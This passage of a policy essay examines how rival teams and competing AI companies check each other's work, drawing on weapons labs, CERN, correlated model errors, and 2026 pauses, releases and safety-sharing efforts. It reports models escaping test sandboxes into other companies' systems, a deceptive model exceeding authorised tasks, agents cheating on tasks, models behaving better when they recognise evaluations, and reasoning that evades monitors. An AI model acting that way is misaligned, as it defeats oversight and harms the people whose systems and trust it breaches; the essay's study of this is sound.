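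The number of organizations is a poor predictor of how safe these programs were. Centralized programs have both the best and the worst records, and American power companies improved a great deal while remaining separate. In the programs with better records, someone who did not have to meet the schedule could stop the work, and someone was responsible for making sure that people at the controls learned about incidents elsewhere and understood them. Chernobyl's operators were given a rule about the rods but not the reason for it, and they treated it as flexible.

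Five programs are too few to show how much each feature matters, especially since the features tend to occur together. The Navy's program also had stable technology and plenty of money. Still, the features are specific enough for an AI developer to copy. A safety team that can block a release should not report to an executive whose bonus depends on the release date, whether that executive works for a company or a government. If several companies develop AI, they would also need a body like INPO to pass warnings between them, backed by a regulator. A single project could order its teams to share warnings, but they might still keep secrets from each other, as the Soviet ministries did.

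## Rival teams inside a single programme

A single owner can also pay two teams to work on the same problem and check each other. The US government has done this with nuclear weapons since 1952, and CERN, a popular model for international AI projects, does it with particle detectors. If the arrangement works, a merged AI project could have independent checks without a commercial race.

### A second weapons laboratory

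Until 1952 Los Alamos was the only American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. Edward Teller thought it was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. He and the physicist Ernest Lawrence founded a second laboratory at Livermore, California. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) gives Teller's complaint as one reason for creating it. Supporters also hoped that competition would improve the work and that a second group would not share the first one's blind spots.

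The early results were poor. Los Alamos tested a hydrogen device two months after Livermore opened, so it did not need the second laboratory to do that. Livermore's first designs failed in 1953 and 1954. Having two laboratories also did not prevent the lithium-7 mistake in the 1954 Castle Bravo test, because they rarely reviewed each other's work at the time.

The two laboratories later held more than 50 formal design competitions, which produced warheads small enough for submarine missiles and explosives less likely to go off in an accident. According to *Warhead politics*, a thesis on the two laboratories, an informal rule against duplicating each other's work helped shape their strategies. Rivalry made the weapons safer to handle but also more capable, which was much of its purpose. A government that set up rival AI teams could easily get faster progress along with the extra checks.

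The best-known correction came in the 1980s, when Livermore was developing an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to shoot down missiles. Teller told officials in Washington that the work was nearly ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons program, thought this was badly misleading, but the laboratory's director would not send his correction. Physicists at Los Alamos argued that the measuring instruments were producing part of the signal, and the National Academies report credits Los Alamos with showing that the concept was infeasible. Woodruff had seen the problem from inside Livermore, but it took physicists who did not answer to its director to press the point.

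### Reviewing weapons that nobody can test

Since the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, the laboratories have had to judge their weapons from simulations and partial experiments. AI developers have a similar problem, because they cannot safely give a powerful model a real chance to seize control and see what it does.

Each year the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore report on whether their weapons are safe and reliable. Under a process that began in 2008, each director also asks the other laboratory to assess those weapons. The visiting team uses its own computer codes and physics models, including different equations for how plutonium behaves, and reports directly to the director who asked. The law also requires a "red team" to attack the designers' assumptions. Its members come from both laboratories and from Sandia, which makes the non-nuclear parts.

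The National Academies committee judged this system "healthy and robust", but some of the committee's best examples involve people from outside the American laboratories. A British reviewer who had not worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error that Sandia's own reviewers had missed in a safety feature. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both laboratories adopted it. The laboratories supplied the examples. Without nuclear tests, nobody knows how many mistakes the reviewers have missed.

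The two laboratories may also be becoming less independent of each other. Staff move between them, and the government encourages them to share codes and methods. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes its ties with Livermore as closer than ever and presents this as a strength. The committee wanted the laboratories to keep separate design teams that use different methods, because two teams running the same code would probably agree even if the code were wrong.

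Reviewers seem to work better together when no contract depends on the result. In a contest to design a replacement warhead in the 2000s, each team had to criticize the other's design in a large meeting that included government officials. The criticism improved both designs, but the National Academies committee found that it left "deep-seated negative feelings" that were still present years later. The annual reviews do not decide funding, and laboratory directors told the committee that they work because nobody wins or loses.

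Reviewers cannot force anyone to act on their findings. In some cases the Air Force or Navy did not make a fix that reviewers recommended, perhaps because of the cost.

### Two detectors on one accelerator

CERN is governed by a council in which each member state has one vote, and which approves the budget and appoints the director-general. CERN decides which experiments to allow, but the large ones are mostly self-governing. Universities and institutes from many countries build and pay for most of each detector, and they elect the experiment's leaders. In 1992, four groups proposed general-purpose detectors for the Large Hadron Collider. Two merged to form ATLAS. CERN chose ATLAS and a third proposal, CMS, and rejected the fourth.

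CERN's ATLAS and CMS detectors look for the same particles with different magnets and different materials for measuring energy. Each detector cost roughly half a billion Swiss francs to build, while the accelerator they share cost more than four billion, so CERN duplicated the cheaper part. An AI project could similarly pay for one expensive training run and have two separate teams test the resulting model.

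Before the announcement of the Higgs boson in 2012, each team analyzed its own data and was supposed to keep the results from the other, although rumors circulated. CMS also fixed its methods before looking at the new data where the particle might appear, so that nobody could adjust the analysis to get a signal. On July 4 both teams reported a new particle of about the same mass. Each signal was about five standard deviations strong, which random noise would produce only about once in 3.5 million tries.

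In December 2015 both teams reported a small excess of photon pairs at about six times the Higgs boson's mass, a possible sign of a new particle. The probability that chance alone would produce an excess as strong at any of the masses searched was about 1 in 50 for ATLAS and about 1 in 9 for CMS. Neither team claimed a discovery, but theorists wrote some 500 papers about what the particle might be. By August 2016 each team had several times as much data, and the excess had disappeared.

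Separate detectors do not protect against coincidence, especially when each team runs hundreds of searches. CERN could safely wait for more data because the false alarm hurt nobody. The detectors also share the accelerator, much of the simulation software and the theory that predicts the background noise, so a mistake in any of these could mislead both teams.

### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

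In September 2011 the OPERA experiment at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory reported that neutrinos from CERN, 730 kilometers away, were arriving about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team had spent months looking for a mistake and asked other physicists to help. In November it repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same result. This ruled out one suspected error, but the team had used the same timing equipment both times.

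ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, provided the first independent evidence against the result. Theorists had calculated that neutrinos traveling faster than light would lose energy on the way, and ICARUS found no sign of this. In February 2012 OPERA reported that a fiber-optic cable carrying its time signal had been loosely connected and that one of its clocks ran at slightly the wrong rate. In March ICARUS timed the neutrinos itself and found that they traveled at about the speed of light. Soon afterward, OPERA's two leaders resigned following a divisive vote of no confidence.

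ICARUS could show that something was probably wrong, but only people with access to OPERA's equipment could find the loose cable. A rival AI company has the same difficulty if it can query a model but cannot inspect how its developer trained it.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Teams that work separately are not always independent. Engineers sometimes protect a critical system by having several teams each write a version of the same program, then running all the versions and accepting the majority answer. This method relies on the versions failing independently.

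Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss them. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests before the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

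Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed together.

Using programmers from different universities did little to prevent shared faults, since each one that Knight and Leveson first examined appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as the others.

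The study used one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Supporters of the voting method criticized the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccuracy. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence suggests, not that it is useless.

### How alike AI models' mistakes are

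AI companies have at least as much in common as those students did. They use similar architectures, data and training methods, and researchers move between them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the entry test, 27 never failed in a million cases. The rest often failed together, mostly because many of them drew the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing those points. In more than half of the pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

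Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote among three. But a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the first figure. Without it, the average for one program would have been about 173. Voting was very good at removing unusual failures but much worse at removing common ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes, and even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. By the same measure, Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth four to six votes. This comparison may favor people, because the answer counted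 as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

| Who made the mistakes | What the researchers counted | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 student programs | Cases where at least two failed, in a million | About 127 | 1,255 |
| 48 AI-written programs | Cases where at least two failed, in a million | About 115 | 429 |
| Nine AI judges | Questions that all nine got wrong, in 1,000 | Fewer than 1 | 51 |

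Some of this overlap occurs because hard questions can make people or models fail together even when they do not think alike. But in Kohli's study, difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than choosing accurate ones. If two models each accept a false claim with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested tools that read models' internal activity to judge whether claims are true, and reports a correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different ones. At an error rate of 20%, the lower correlation reduces the chance of a shared mistake from 9.8% to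 8.2%. Halving the error rate to 10% reduces it to 4.2% even within one family. In the paper's tests, mixing families reduced shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.9% with one tool and slightly increased them with another.

Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, about twice the rate predicted from the similarity between pairs of models. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but no vote among these models could have solved any of them.

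It is unclear whether better models will be more alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, and they saw the same pattern on a second leaderboard of 349 models. But Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways on programming problems. Votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, or 24% if one model wrote all five.

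A majority can also outvote the one model that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), on 98.4% of the questions at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. Investigating why one model disagrees may therefore be more useful than counting votes, if somebody can work out which answer is right.

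### What rival teams cost and need

Checking takes a lot of skilled people's time. Each American weapons laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year. In the 1990s two teams spent years separately reassessing one warhead, and the laboratories then replaced this with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome. The managers of an AI project under pressure to release a model would be even more tempted to cut such work.

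The teams need separate reporting lines, so that no manager can block a finding as Livermore's director blocked Woodruff's letter. They also need access to each other's work, which one owner can order but competing companies may refuse. Finally, they need different methods, because two AI teams that start from the same model and use the same tests would have little real independence. At least one team should build its own tests and, ideally, train its own models on different data.

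Even well-separated teams may not question the programme's purpose. Los Alamos and Livermore both depend on the government's demand for nuclear weapons, so neither has much reason to argue that the country needs fewer of them. Two teams in a national AI project could likewise find flaws in each other's models while agreeing that the project should continue.

Finally, somebody must be able to act when the teams disagree, and it helps to decide the response in advance. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two versions of its control program and turned the signals red if their answers differed. An AI project could similarly hold back a model until both safety teams are satisfied or an outside board settles the dispute. The project would lose more by delaying a release than a railway loses by stopping a train, especially with a foreign rival close behind, and the rule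 would not protect against a danger that both teams had missed.

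## How competing AI companies have handled speed and release

The managers of a two-team AI project would sometimes have to hold back a model because one team had doubts about it. Competing American companies held back models several times in 2026 while rivals were close behind. The companies had also written into their safety policies what they might do if a rival was less careful.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

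OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers models that could be dangerous in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level of ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A group of safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's top leadership decides.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI writes that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

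This reasoning is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who can already use one company's unprotected model gains little from access to another, but a second system that might escape control adds to the danger.

Anthropic had a similar exception in its 2025 policy, and in February 2026, according to Time, it dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards beforehand. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Similarly, in the version of Armstrong's model where everyone can see everyone's progress, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Such a promise is weak when three companies are nearly level, because each can reasonably believe that it isn't ahead.

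Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that one developer's security measures do much less good if other developers don't adopt them.

If every company reserves the right to match a careless rival, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them, as in Polborn's model. Reserving that right publicly could also encourage caution. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to hold back now. But the threat works only on a company that wants its rivals to stay careful, and a developer that thinks the dangers are exaggerated may not care whether they do.

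### Anthropic's restricted release

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it was so good at hacking. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations, which used it to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

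On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. An Anthropic executive said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic kept Mythos, its best model, from most customers for about two months despite a very competitive market. That was real restraint, but it may not have lost Anthropic much money. The company seems to have been ahead in hacking ability, so customers could not get the same capability elsewhere. A limited release also advertises how powerful a model is. If criminals had used Mythos to attack hospitals or banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably new regulation.

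The delay mainly gave defenders time. If the best open-weight models are still six to seven months behind in hacking ability, as Epoch AI estimated, some should by now be about as good as Mythos was in April.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed a serious accident. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models broke out of the environment meant to isolate them, then got into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

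On August 7, OpenAI also concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. As it rebuilt its research systems to a higher security standard, it moved safety work onto the rebuilt systems first.

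OpenAI also decided in advance how to respond to alarms. If monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a rival that skipped it could do about 20% more of that work on the same chips. This is one of the few figures a company has published for the slowdown from safety measures that the race models assume.

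This was the first time OpenAI had paused development for safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing once a model became this dangerous, so the written promise may have influenced the decision. But OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework, which it had called "the foundation" of its approach as recently as May.

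On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. The company released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, less than four weeks after the first warning. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

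OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after the first escape had proved insufficient. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now has no live internet connection and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

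During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

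| Decision in 2026 | What the company held back | For how long | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General release of Mythos-class models | About two months | A lead over rivals, and fear of being blamed for attacks |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | A breach of another company's systems |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | The risk of a third escape |
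| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a successor in November | Faults that customers would have noticed |

OpenAI says it made the September pause "at a real competitive cost", but has not quantified it. It also had selfish reasons to stop, since another escape could have led to lawsuits and scared off investors. Both pauses came after models had escaped. They show that a company with rivals will stop when something goes visibly wrong, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop because of a danger that was not yet visible.

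A shortage of computing power is another possible reason to slow down. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The shortage could help explain a slower release, but it is a poor explanation for the strict conditions on restarting research.

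Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join OpenAI's first pause. Days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Gan's model predicts that rivals will respond only partly to one company's restraint, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a stronger response if the company can commit to going slowly. A two-week pause is a weak commitment, so Anthropic's decision to carry on doesn't rule out the second prediction.

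### Models that stay inside the companies

Withholding a model from customers doesn't necessarily slow the race, because its developer can keep using it. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to Axios, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, so the article can't show how common these views are.

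Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent customers from misusing them but would do little about loss of control, since the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could delay releases.

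An unreleased model can also speed up research. In early September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", as Curi and colleagues report. A company that delays a release but lets such a system work on the next model may look restrained while it is racing. Fudenberg and Koh found that this kind of hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. The exception in OpenAI's policy applies only when a competitor *releases* a dangerous system, so it gives OpenAI no formal way to respond to one that a competitor uses in secret.

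### How differently competing models behave

If competition made every developer careless, their models should be unreliable in similar ways. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on assigned tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
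| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Google models differ by almost 55 percentage points, although the same company made both and faced the same rivals each time. Market structure alone therefore can't determine how a model behaves. Google sells the Flash line as faster and cheaper, and it may have trained this Flash model less carefully or had worse methods at the time.

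The tracker doesn't show that competition is harmless, because every model in the table comes from a competitive market and there is no other group to compare them with. All of them might have cheated less if their makers had taken longer. But the three leading companies have the lowest cheating rates, which would be surprising if racing were the main cause of cheating. In Armstrong's model, weaker teams have to take risks that stronger ones can avoid, which may explain the pattern. Five AI models are far too few to test that explanation.

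GPT-6.2 Astra's score may also overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026).

Customers tend to notice eventually when a model cheats, so competition has a fair chance of reducing cheating. A public ranking should help, because buyers can compare models without running the tests themselves. Under a single national project, Gray Swan could still test the models, but buyers could not switch to a better-behaved American alternative.

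### Trying to slow down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing the frontier. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned, saying that neither his company nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI soon supported the idea of slowing down. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing.

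ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarizes Amodei's plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for the others, and Altman promised to follow. The leading developers would then agree, with help from democratic governments, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

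Amodei also wants agreements with authoritarian governments, and he ranks them by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose a country little strategic advantage and could make development much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other.

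Comparing AI competition to the nuclear arms race is useful for understanding companies' motives, but less useful for understanding how rivals could check on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from satellites, whereas outsiders mostly cannot see how fast a company's research is moving.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits based on *perplexity*, a measure of progress that scores how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a series of such thresholds. To pass each one, a company would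 have to show that it had enough safeguards, and the first would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

Perplexity is easy to calculate but an awkward basis for a limit. Scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and divides it the same way. A company near the limit would also have a reason to improve its models in ways the score doesn't measure, such as training them to use tools or letting them run longer before answering.

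The proposal also leaves out the hardest parts of a common rule. It doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also doesn't want to solve the problem by merging. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power".

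Critics suspect the companies' motives because a limit on new capabilities could protect today's leaders from competitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention would mainly serve these incumbents. Even if the companies are sincere, they may benefit from a particular rule, so their support is weak evidence that it would make AI safer, though it makes the rule easier to pass.

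### The antitrust obstacle

A company can legally slow down on its own, but agreeing with competitors to do so risks breaking antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from jointly restricting what they sell. On September 18, 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the plaintiffs treat the company leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement. American courts usually want evidence that competitors actually agreed, so similar public statements may not be enough.

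Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Both may be right, because sharing safety methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing on how fast to train models. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

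Antitrust law helps keep AI research distributed, but it also makes it harder for companies to agree on a common rule. The government could avoid this problem by imposing the rule itself, since a speed limit set by Congress would not be an agreement among competitors.

### The White House Accord

The government has not done that so far. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, it would therefore not slow the race.

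Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check for.

The Accord could still be useful if the auditors find problems that the companies would prefer to ignore. But when the nuclear power companies inspected each other, a regulator could shut down their plants. The Accord gives nobody the authority to overrule an AI company that rejects an auditor's finding.

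### Whether any rule reaches China

No Chinese developer signed the Accord. When American companies began to call for pacing, China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

The risk that China would catch up is a good objection to a long pause, but not to the pauses that have happened. The longest delay to a release in 2026 was about two months, and the American lead over China is around seven to nine months. The United States could therefore delay by that long several times before China caught up, but it could not keep doing so unless it rebuilt its lead in between. OpenAI and Anthropic do risk falling behind other companies within weeks, but those companies are mostly American,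 and an American law could bind all of them.

A few existing rules affect Chinese developers, including the European Union's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) explains that the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market or fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission some influence over Chinese companies with European customers. But the Act does not limit how fast anyone trains models, and some lawyers think its exemption for research covers internal testing.

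The United States restricts China's access to chips. Since November 19, 2026, it has required licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot AI expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses this access completely.

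Chip controls slow China without its agreement, so they are not a rule that both sides share. They could make pacing safer for the American companies by lengthening their lead, if the companies use the extra time for safety work and not to get further ahead. They also make a treaty harder to negotiate, because China has little reason to accept a speed limit from a country that is already trying to slow it down.

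## How safety information moves between AI companies and to outsiders

People who discover a danger in an AI model often don't work for the company that can fix it. In 2025 and 2026, safety information passed between AI companies, from companies to outside evaluators and governments, and from employees to people who might act on it. Merging the companies would remove some of the obstacles to sharing this information, mainly those caused by rivalry. But several problems became known because of outsiders whom a merged project could have excluded.

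### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Each relaxed some safeguards for the other so that the tests would show how the models behaved without them.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were far too willing to help simulated users with projects such as making drugs or planning attacks. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's models and was the only model tested without a worrying tendency to flatter users.

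Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that OpenAI found Anthropic's Claude models good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The models also often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, which prevented some mistakes but made them less useful. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models resisted *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, while general chat models like GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

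So each company published some results that made its competitor look good. But the tests covered only models that were already public, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. The companies probably left out unreleased models because a rival that studied one could learn how to copy it. Engadget reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools that same month for allegedly using Claude while building new GPT models. Anthropic told Wired that it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

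Two teams in a merged project could study each other's models before release, much as Los Alamos and Livermore assess each other's warheads. They would see more than OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models, but their shared employer could decide not to publish what they found.

### A joint warning about models' reasoning

In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper led by Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another AI can check these steps for signs that a model plans to misbehave. The researchers warned that developers could easily lose this advantage. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide its real reasons, and some new designs might not reason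 in words at all. The researchers asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release it.

This warning spread easily because it gave away no trade secrets and every company benefited from the others' caution. Acting on the warning is harder for a company if a model with unreadable reasoning would perform better.

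In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute concluded that other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's visible reasoning. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, published in November, found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training. Monitoring could therefore get worse as pretraining improves, even if every company followed the 2025 advice.

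A single project could accept a less capable model to keep the model's reasoning readable, without losing customers to a rival. However, a secret American project might not let a British institute test its models, and then nobody outside would know whether it had kept the reasoning readable at the expense of capability.

### What companies share through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI systems, attempts to misuse them, and dangerous new capabilities. The agreement left out Elon Musk's AI company, now SpaceXAI, and all Chinese developers.

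The Forum could become the AI industry's version of the body through which nuclear power companies share information about incidents, but it does not inspect its members or check that they act on a warning. The public also has very little evidence of what members tell each other. In the best-known example, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese attempts at *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. This has some value for safety because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects the companies' sales.

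Sharing is easiest when the companies face a common adversary, and harder when a company would have to warn its competitors about an embarrassing fault in its own model. Employees of a merged project would not have to worry about helping a competitor, though they might still hide a fault from their managers. The merged project would have no more reason to warn outside developers than the Forum's members do.

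### Two discoveries of the same kind

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both promptly told the US government. The weaknesses don't affect the newest American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

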